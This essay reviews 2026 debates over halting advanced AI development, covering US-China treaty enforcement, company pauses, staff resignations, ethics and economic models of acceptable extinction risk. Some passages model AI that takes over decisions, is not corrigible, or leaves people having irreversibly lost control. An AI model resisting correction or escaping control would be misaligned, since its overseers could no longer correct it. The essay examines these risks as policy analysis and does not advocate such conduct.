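The draft treaty would give China a further reason to join. Once China and the US were both members, they would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other, although sales of chipmaking machines would still need the Executive Council's consent. In effect, the US would give up much of its current export controls on chips in return for inspections. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, which China has less reason to accept.

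American companies might be a greater obstacle. The AI Futures Project expects the leading ones to oppose Plan A strongly, because they stand to gain the most power without it. A large American lead makes a deal more attractive to China but less attractive to those companies. Without that lead, the US would have less to give up, but China would have less to gain from a deal. Both governments would need to believe that the race was more dangerous than losing some advantage.

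### Two conclusions from a short lead

People who want to keep building advanced AI argue that the US has no time to pause if it is six to nine months ahead of China. A one-year halt by American companies would then put China in front, and nobody knows whether Chinese companies would be more careful.

People who want a halt draw the opposite conclusion. If the lead is that short, the winner of a race would have less than a year to align a superintelligence before a rival finished its own, and Lifland thinks alignment will take several years. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, winning the race would mean that the US caused the disaster a few months before China would have.

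A country might be unable to safely stop developing advanced AI and also unable to safely win a race to build it. That is the strongest reason to seek an agreement, but it does not make one easier to get. Whether stopping or racing seems more dangerous depends largely on how likely a race is to end in extinction.

An agreement that often fails can still be better than racing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose racing carries a 40% risk of extinction, and an authoritarian rival has a 10% chance of winning if humanity survives. Someone who considers the rival's victory half as bad as extinction scores it as 50 and extinction as 100, so the expected loss from racing is 43. Now suppose the two countries sign an agreement that is as likely to collapse as to hold. If it holds, nobody dominates and the risk of extinction falls to 10%. If it collapses, the race resumes with the two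 sides level, the risk of extinction returns to 40%, and the rival wins half the time that humanity survives. With the agreement, the expected loss is about 33.

If racing carries only a 5% risk, and an agreement that holds would again cut it by three-quarters, the expected losses are about 10 for racing and 15 for the agreement, so racing is better. People who disagree about a halt may therefore have the same opinion of the Chinese government and differ only in how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

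### Pause, negotiate, then resume slowly

Lifland wants the US to pause first and then negotiate something like Plan A or the draft treaty. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, Lifland's plan is for American companies to resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the US looks for ways to slow China down.

An American pause that would end if China refused to cooperate would not simply give China the lead in AI. It would also give China better evidence of American intentions than another speech would, because a government that asks for a halt while its companies race ahead looks as if it wants others to stop first.

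An agreement could take longer to negotiate than the American lead would last. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START I. If the American lead is nine months at most, China could keep talking until it had caught up, then refuse to sign. American officials would also have to decide when the talks had failed, probably from ambiguous evidence and under heavy pressure from companies that wanted to resume development.

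A short pause with a fixed end date would reduce that danger, since China would know it had limited time to respond, but it would also leave less time to agree on inspections. Lifland's plan looks better if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, because then they would also slow down during the talks.

### What could go wrong with a halt

A ban needs a way to deal with countries that break it or never sign. Under the draft treaty, governments would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Given credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them with a military strike. That member would have to explain the attack publicly, avoid harming civilians where practical, and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

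Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. China and the US do, and a promise not to retaliate would offer little assurance once a data centre in either country had been struck. The threat of a strike is more believable against smaller countries, but they are also the least able to build superintelligence.

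The AI Futures Project proposes enforcing the deal by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the US build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could quickly reach them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips so that the other could not take them. The group calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building so many data centres is wise only if this threat is reliable. If the chips survived, the two countries would start a new race with far more computing power than they have now.

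Secret projects become a greater threat the longer a halt lasts, because chips improve and a small team might discover a way to build powerful AI with very few of them. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could have to choose between the risk that a hidden project succeeds and the risk of ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Faulty intelligence reports could lead them to end the treaty even if no hidden project existed.

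Governments could also misuse the powers a halt would give them. They would know where every large group of chips was, and could question researchers and track their jobs. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because it might leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under the controls for many years before they were needed.

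The halt might also never end. The draft treaty has no expiry date, and either the US or China could block any loosening of it even after the danger had passed, perhaps because it was behind in AI. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

These rules would make the treaty hard to leave legally, but a powerful country might simply ignore them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much better. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think the world might not survive even one superintelligence, though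 it has so far survived those four exceptions.

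## The case for stopping alone, and the ethics of taking part

An international halt depends on governments that may never agree, but a company can stop its own work at any time, and a researcher can resign. Some people think anyone who believes AI may kill everyone should stop working on it immediately and publicly say why, whatever their competitors do. They argue that it is wrong to help build such a thing even if others will build it anyway. They also argue that a withdrawal would slow the field a little and help persuade outsiders that the danger is real.

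Even people who think the danger is extreme doubt that one developer's withdrawal would be enough. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that Sam Altman could not save the world by trying to shut down OpenAI, because the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. Stopping alone therefore makes most sense as a moral duty or as a step towards a wider halt.

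### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is the best-known example. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In posts quoted in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

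In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop advanced AI. Coxon, who left the industry altogether, said his colleagues could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

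Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He kept his job and believed Anthropic was trying its best, but he said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that a solution was not clearly on track.

Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and then published his plan for pacing. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That seems right about the size of the danger, but people who agree on the danger can still disagree about what would happen if they left. It could also have been right for Coxon to leave and for Hubinger to stay, because Coxon was helping to make models more capable, while Hubinger studies how to align them.

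Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views within five days, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Four days after Coxon resigned, the heads of four leading companies endorsed slower development. Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind, so it is unclear how much Coxon influenced him. Later resignations may also have less effect, because warnings from departing researchers become less newsworthy as more of them leave.

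An employee can also warn the public without quitting first. A post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) argued that worried people at AI companies should publicly oppose the race and support a ban on artificial general intelligence. In his reply, Hubinger did part of this by telling the public how dangerous he thought his own industry was.

### Alexander's objection and Mowshowitz's answer

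In *Against SURA*, published on 31 October, Alexander (2026) objects to the view that careful companies and their staff should stop unilaterally, which he calls SURA. Under SURA, as he describes it, worried employees should quit whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors. He says SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues without them.

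By his account, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely until about 2023, so they prepared for Plan C, the last-minute pause by careful companies. After ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, they put more effort into getting a global pause, and he thinks they were right to. He now thinks they have gone too far and are sacrificing Plan C for "infinitesimal increased chances" of a global pause, or for no increase at all. If everyone who worries about alignment leaves the leading companies, nobody there will insist on using the lead for safety.

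RogerDearnaley made a numerical argument against stopping alone in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post about Anthropic's delay to its next model. He supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the crucial systems quickly, but only 60% if anyone else in the race does. Under those assumptions, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

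How bad Anthropic's withdrawal would be depends on its chance of getting there first. If that chance is one in three, the overall chance of a good outcome is 67% with Anthropic in the race (1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 60%) and 60% without it. This assumes that withdrawing changes nothing else. If the shock made other companies or governments careful enough to raise the 60% to 70%, stopping would be the better choice. The 80% is also a guess about how safe Anthropic is, and people at any company are likely to overrate their own care. Another commenter expected that Amodei privately puts the risk very low, possibly below 1%, if his company reaches superintelligence first with him in charge.

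Mowshowitz answered *Against SURA* on 2 November. He puts the burden of proof on the people doing the building, who need "a damn good reason" to continue if their work might kill everyone. In his summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims:

- Alignment is very unlikely to succeed, at least under race conditions.
- Racing to superintelligence under these conditions is wrong in itself, whatever its results.
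- Racing uses up valuable time.
- Resignations help to raise awareness and bring about a pause.

Mowshowitz replies that these are important arguments for SURA but not the only ones, so SURA could be a good idea even if all four were false. He is very unsure about the first. He does not usually judge acts by fixed moral rules, but he thinks building something that might kill everyone breaks such rules. He considers it obvious that resigning with a public warning works, and Coxon's thread is evidence that it at least raises awareness.

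He also agrees that the world as a whole should seek a global pause while preparing the fallback, but denies that each person or group must do both. Some people can campaign for companies to stop while others work on alignment inside them. This is a good answer as long as the campaigners do not drive the alignment researchers out of the companies.

Decker, writing on the same day, feared that they would. He warned that if critics make refusing to work for an AI company "a condition of being a decent person", the companies will stop listening to them. He also thinks it is too early to stop, because AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least the next three years. He expects a pause now to look as silly in hindsight as OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Even if he is right about the three years, a company that waits has to recognise the right moment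 to stop, and by then it will have more money at stake.

### A pause that can end

The next day, Irving argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea, and had admitted as much deep into his post. Irving proposes a pause that a company can reverse:

1. A leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. It could stop only its frontier training runs, or smaller research projects on capabilities as well.
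2. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. It invites other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition over time.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products, and does not simply fire them.
4. If the pause does not cause others to pause, it resumes training.

This avoids much of what Alexander fears. The company keeps its researchers and its income, and can go back to preparing for Plan C if nobody follows. It mainly loses time, which could still be serious, since Amodei writes that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A company that paused for two months might lose first place, but it would probably stay close enough to the front for its safety research to matter.

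The pause would also test the sincerity of executives who say they would slow down if their rivals did. But the company that paused would have to judge when the attempt had failed, while investors pressed it to resume. Rivals could wait out a short deadline, but with no deadline the company might stay paused long after it was clear that nobody would follow.

Outsiders would need to know that the pause was real. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had timed its six-week delay to follow a round of pretraining, when it would have been busy with later stages of training anyway. Under the stricter version of Irving's pause, the company would stop all capability research, so a convenient gap between training runs would not count. Embedded evaluators could confirm that the research had stopped.

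### "We are the good guys"

On 28 November, Vitalik criticised Alexander's fallback using one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. In it, Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people in the right from weapons that work equally well for anyone. He put logical debate in the first group, because in good conditions the people who are right can offer better evidence, and violence in the second, because "the bad guys' punches hit just as hard".

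Vitalik thinks a race to superintelligence is the second kind too, because any developer can claim to be the good one that must get there first. The fastest developer wins, and it need not be the most careful. He would rather people treat each other in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Stopping passes that test, since nobody would build a dangerous AI if every developer stopped. He says he has only medium confidence in these views.

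Alexander could reply that the test is about what would happen if everyone behaved well, while his fallback is for a world in which they don't. Some claims to be careful are also easier for outsiders to check than others. A developer that lets evaluators watch its work and publish what they find gives the public more reason to trust it than one that only describes its good intentions.

In his actual reply, which Pace quotes, Alexander rejects the idea that people should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender" if bargaining fails. He thinks American politics is vicious but still supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and he would not want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

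Pace answered on 3 December with his own analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, an AI safety company switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

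The two sets of analogies differ in whether the better side is itself a danger to everyone. A Ukrainian victory would not kill everyone, but a careful company that builds superintelligence first might. Alexander's nuclear example is the closest, because those weapons could kill nearly everyone. But nuclear weapons can deter an attack without being fired, while a superintelligence has to be switched on to protect anyone. So the careful company is something like Ukraine if its AI would be far safer than a rival's, and more like the second militia if it would be only slightly safer.

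### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams describes this kind of choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has just finished his doctorate in chemistry, has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says the research will go on without George. If George refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal.

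Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall results, would conclude that George should take the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objects that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what George does himself. He thinks people have a special responsibility for their own actions. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the central convictions of his life, and Williams thinks it attacks George's integrity to expect him to set it aside whenever other people's plans change which act has the best results.

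Williams thought that results sometimes matter. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers Jim a choice: if he shoots one villager himself, the other nineteen will go free. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but denied that the answer is as obvious as utilitarians would have to say.

Williams's argument gives a researcher like Coxon a good reason to leave even if a keener replacement takes over his work. That reason comes from his own convictions, so it doesn't show that everyone else should leave. Amodei writes that he has worked on AI for twelve years because he believes it could "dramatically raise the quality of human life". He might say that building AI carefully is how he acts on his convictions. The argument is also about people, and a company has no conscience of its own, although its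 founders and employees do.

George's case differs from a safety-minded company's in a way that counts against the company. If he takes the job, the weapons research slows down, because he is less zealous than his rival. A safety-minded company has to stay near the front, and by Amodei's own account a company that leads speeds up the field. Another difference favors the company, which hopes to make AI safe, whereas George can't make nerve gas safe.

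A company that could prevent a disaster by taking part is in a less certain position than Jim, who can see the villagers and knows fairly well what will happen if he refuses. An AI executive has only uncertain estimates of what rivals would do, from people whose jobs depend on staying in the race.

### When somebody else would do it

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse in its title. One of his examples is a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons and says that someone equally good would otherwise take the job. Glover distinguishes the claim that one person's act makes too small a difference to matter from the claim that it makes no difference at all.

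To test the claim about small differences, Glover imagines a hundred hungry villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred bandits come, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

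If the work of the 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading AI companies has a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, or 160,000 per staff member if divided equally. The equal split is crude, and because extinction is all-or-nothing, it is more accurate to say that each person slightly raises its probability. Even so, researchers cannot dismiss their part just because thousands of others are also taking part.

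This does not answer a scientist who really would make no difference because a replacement would do identical work. Glover accepts that the excuse can then succeed if we judge by results alone. But he warns that people who use it often overlook side effects. A refusal may encourage others to refuse, and a respected scientist who takes part makes the work look respectable.

He also considers a principle that he names after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that even if lies rule the world, a person can refuse to let them rule through him. Someone who follows this principle strictly would leave an AI company whatever the consequences, but leaving to avoid personal wrongdoing may make other people worse off.

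Companies use the same excuse as Glover's scientist. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a firm commitment to pause, on the grounds that less careful companies would take the lead if it slowed down alone. A company can consistently believe that AI would arrive without it and that its own presence makes AI safer. It is harder to believe both that its researchers are good enough to keep it at the front and that the field would move just as fast without them, because the better the company is, the less likely it is that an equally good one would replace it.

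The excuse is also stronger for some employees than for others. If a replacement would be slightly worse at the job, a capabilities researcher who quits slows the race a little, while an alignment researcher who quits sets safety research back a little. SURA's call for both to quit is therefore less convincing for the alignment researcher, unless their work mainly makes the models easier to sell or reassures people who ought to be alarmed.

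### Consent

Almost none of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have agreed to the risk. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched an advertising campaign about this. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, who complained that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with" building superintelligence.

People impose small risks of death on strangers without asking, for example whenever they drive. Most of us accept this because the risk from each trip is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers have to obey laws that voters can change. But Hubinger's figure for the risk from AI is above 10%, and the companies largely decide for themselves how much risk to take.

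If everyone had to agree first, a single objector could stop almost anything, including road building. Häggström suggests a more realistic standard, the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody has polled the world on this, but josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites a related Associated Press-NORC poll of Americans, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. This is good evidence that most Americans don't want the current pace, but weaker evidence of what they think about the risk of extinction, because many respondents may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

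Someone who rejects the race can still prefer that a careful company stay in it, if the company actually lowers the risk of dying. The lack of consent is therefore a stronger objection to the race than to a company that makes it safer. But each company decides for itself whether it makes the race safer, and the people at risk have no chance to disagree.

Some people reply that nobody has consented to a delay either. Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", and people with fatal diseases might die waiting for cures. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) makes the same point as Bostrom, that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. It also warns that a pause could scare off investors and that progress could be hard to restart, so a delay could last much longer than intended.

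People who agree with Williams will not think the two cases are equal. A company that stops work on a possible cure fails to help people, but it doesn't kill them, just as a surgeon who respects a patient's refusal doesn't cause the disease. A utilitarian would give deaths from delay the same weight as deaths from AI. The reply is stronger against a government ban, because the government also prevents others from developing the cures.

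The argument that delaying AI would let people die is much weaker against one company that stops alone. If AI is coming anyway, so are the cures it would make possible, perhaps a little later. A company that says its withdrawal would not delay AI can't also say that people would die because of the delay.

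## How much extinction risk the benefits could justify

For the world as a whole, the benefits of superintelligence might justify some risk of extinction, because a long delay could lead to many deaths. In the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the highest acceptable risk is 97%. Economists studying almost the same question have calculated limits as low as 0.28%, or even lower under some assumptions.

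Most of these calculations have the same structure. Let *W*₁ be the welfare people can expect if someone builds advanced AI and it goes well, *W*₀ their welfare if nobody builds it, and *p* the probability that building it kills everyone. Extinction scores zero. Building it is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *W*₁ > *W*₀,

which means that *p* must be below 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁. If success would make the future twice as good as carrying on without advanced AI, the limit is 50%. If success would make it only 1% better, the limit is about 1%. None of this depends on how large the risk actually is, which the models do not try to estimate.

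### Why great wealth may justify little risk

Economists usually base welfare on consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. Like extra years of life, extra consumption has diminishing returns, and a number called risk aversion describes how quickly those returns diminish. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. If it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last and well-being approaches a ceiling, so economists say that utility is bounded.

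The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what the average American consumes in a year. A typical American estimate values a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, and average consumption is about $40,000. With a risk aversion of 2, this makes a person's well-being in any year

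7 − 1/*c*,

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Death scores 0, life today scores 6, and the ceiling is 7.

Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer. Well-being would rise from 6 to 6.9 points a year, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 13% (1 − 6/6.9). Even infinite wealth would justify only 14%, because extra wealth can add at most 1 point to each year. Now suppose AI left incomes unchanged but doubled the time people had left, from 40 years to 80. Their total well-being would rise from 240 to 480, which justifies a risk of up to 50%, and 400 years would justify 90%. The gains from longer life have no such limit, because every extra year adds another 6 points.

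Jones's main model is more detailed than this example. Consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI, and welfare in the distant future counts for less. AI either raises growth to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of immediate extinction worth accepting in each case.

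| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If risk aversion is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes a value above 1.

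A small change in the yearly risk can also reverse the answer. In a simpler model, Jones lets people choose how long to use an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. With a risk aversion of 1, they should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, by which point the total risk is 4%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, they should never turn the AI on at either level of risk aversion.

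Jones, like Bostrom, thinks poor people have more reason to gamble. This again assumes that they would share in the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households whose share of consumption might shrink as the owners of AI get richer. If these households are risk-averse enough, they would veto AI even when the winners gained enough to compensate them, because nothing guarantees that they would be compensated.

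### Where the 0.28% comes from

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a benevolent planner would choose on humanity's behalf. In their model, growth can rise from 1.75% to 30% a year only if AI takes over the important decisions, because human decision-makers would be too slow. Humanity's survival then depends on whether the AI is aligned and whether it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct mistakes in its goals.

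In the baseline, risk aversion is 1.5 and welfare next year counts for 3% less than welfare this year. The planner should build AI only if:

- the chance of extinction is below 0.28%, when extinction would come immediately or not at all;
- extinction is at least 196 years away, when it is certain to come eventually;
- the chance that the AI is not corrigible is below 1.2%, when this would cause extinction after 50 years and there is also a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction.

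If the risk instead keeps rising as people get richer, the planner should never build it. (One passage gives the first limit as 0.0028%, which is a slip. The table behind it has 0.0028 as a proportion, or 0.28%.)

The first limit falls from 45% to about one in 87,000 when risk aversion rises from 1 to 2. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the people who will actually decide, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk.

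The 0.28% limit also depends on an assumption about how good life already is. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. With a risk aversion of 1.5, that puts their well-being at 99.5% of its ceiling, so even unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones estimates six times. Using Jones's estimate and keeping everything else in the baseline raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. His estimate is easier to defend because it is based on the values that American agencies use to decide how much to spend on saving lives.

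The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could lengthen lives. Growiec and Prettner mention that AI might cure diseases, but they treat this as if it reduced other extinction risks, which they consider tiny compared with the risk from AI. Those other risks may be tiny, but age and disease will kill most people now alive, and Jones's results show how much the justifiable extinction risk rises if AI could delay those deaths.

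The paper is more useful as a warning against comparing people by p(doom) alone. In one of its examples, AI has a 50% chance of arriving, a 50% chance of taking over if it does, and then a 50% chance each of being aligned and of being corrigible. The probability of doom is 19%, and the chance of explosive growth that people survive to enjoy is only 6%. In another example, AI is certain to arrive and will probably take over, but is very likely to be aligned and corrigible. This is a far better gamble, because the probability of doom is slightly lower, at 15%, and the chance of the good outcome is 65%.

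### How much to pay for safety

If AI is coming anyway, society still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption people should be willing to give up, every year forever, to eliminate the risk. They use a risk aversion of 1, because at higher values the planner would either refuse to build AI or give up almost everything. Removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption. Removing a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years would be worth about 25%.

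These shares are so large partly because people in the model are about to become extremely rich. If consumption grows by 30% a year, a society that gives up 87.5% of its consumption returns to its original level in seven years. Governments today don't have that kind of growth, and no amount of spending can buy them complete safety.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers spending that removes only part of the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, that no amount of money could remove half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk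 from 1% to 0.67%.

Nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of safety research would remove, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it, and at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

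Speaking of spending on AI safety, Jones told Stanford's business school in January 2026 that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). Even 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. The conclusion that the world spends too little on safety is much more secure than any of the limits on acceptable risk, because it holds even at a 1% risk and without giving any weight to future generations.

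### People not yet born

Jones's models of acceptable risk include people born later but discount their welfare, and Bostrom's 2026 model leaves them out. Counting their welfare fully can change the answer greatly. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity would last another thousand generations, each as large as today's population and living for 80 years. Together, those generations would live 80,000 years for every person now alive. If superintelligence would lengthen only the lives of people now alive, the highest acceptable extinction risk in Bostrom's model falls from 97% to 1.7%. If it would also give everyone born later 1,400 years of life, the limit is 94%.

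Jones similarly finds that giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the limit from 7% to 3% if AI has no effect on death rates, and raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

These high limits assume that the world must build advanced AI now or never. If it can wait, a delay would do little harm to people who would live a thousand years from now, but extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

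Bostrom made the classic version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He concluded that utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually develops very advanced technology, rather than develop it as fast as possible. Such technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe. Every year of delay loses some of them, but extinction would lose them all. If the universe's resources would last for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of the total, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

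If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch superintelligence for people now alive is when that risk reaches 19%, according to Bostrom's 2026 model. If all that matters is humanity's survival, the only downside of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it, then by the same reasoning the best time to launch is when the risk from AI reaches about 0.9%.

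People who expect other disasters should therefore accept more risk from AI. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a related result, that extinction risk acts like a higher discount rate. If humanity is likely to end sooner anyway, there is less future to protect.

Häggström was surprised that Bostrom, who wrote *Astronomical Waste*, would publish a paper about AI risk that considered only people now alive. Bostrom wrote that he was leaving the perspective that includes future generations for later work, which Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, since superintelligence might kill everyone before the second one appears. He also objects that the model ignores his own concern for future generations, although he is one of the existing people it covers.

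The last objection is the strongest, because if many people now alive want humanity to continue, even a view that counts only their interests should give that wish some weight. The others are weaker, since Bostrom was open about the restriction and the order in which he publishes does not affect whether the model is correct. Häggström does not want the interests of future people to settle everything, though. Bostrom once claimed that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took this literally.

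The person-affecting view has good arguments in its favor. A person who dies of cancer because a cure came late may lose decades of life, whereas someone who is never born misses nothing. Counting everyone who might ever live can also require almost any sacrifice. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would justify a delay of 1,000 years, during which everyone now alive would die, along with dozens of generations of their descendants.

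In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on an argument that would demand such extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They still want governments to do much more to prevent catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports it.

But the person-affecting view has strange results of its own. On this view, if everyone alive happily agreed to have no children, the end of humanity would be no loss. Our choices also affect who will be born, so a policy that made life miserable in 2200 might harm nobody who would have existed anyway. Giving future people some weight avoids both extremes, but there is no agreed way to decide how much. In the example above, counting ten future generations would lower Bostrom's limit from 97% to 62%, and counting a thousand would lower it to 1.7%.

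### Comparing the limits

The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, 10% growth alone would justify slightly less risk than that, and longer lives would justify far more. The limits above 90% apply only if the world cannot wait for AI to become safer. Rows marked "recalculated" in the table change an assumption in the published model.

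| Model | Main assumptions | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | Risk aversion 1.5, growth of 30% a year, lives no longer | 0.28% |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recalculated | Only humanity's survival counts, and waiting cuts the risk by 10% a year | 0.9% |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recalculated | Now or never; a thousand future generations count, but only people now alive live longer | 1.7% |
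| Jones | Risk aversion 2, growth of 10% a year | 4.9% |
| Jones | Risk aversion 2, infinite consumption | 7.1% |
| Growiec and Prettner, recalculated | Their baseline, with Jones's value for a year of life | 16% |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* | Only people now alive count, and waiting cuts the risk by 10% a year | 19% |
| Jones | Risk aversion 2, growth of 10% a year, death rate halved | 29% |
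| Growiec and Prettner | Their baseline, with a risk aversion of 1 | 45% |
| Jones | Risk aversion 2, infinite consumption, death rate halved, more weight on the future | 91% |
| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* | Now or never; only people now alive count, and they gain 1,400-year lives | 97% |

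## What extra time would buy

Waiting makes AI safer only if people use the time to learn how to make it safe, and AI systems that are already running could cause a disaster in the meantime. So a slowdown lowers the overall risk only if safety research reduces the danger faster than the wait adds to it. Amodei believes a slowdown would now lower the risk, unlike in 2023. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the condition as an equation and works out when it holds.

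### Two kinds of danger

Gan models the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Both milestones come from the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The project judges that, at full speed, the period would last 18 months and have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which here means that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

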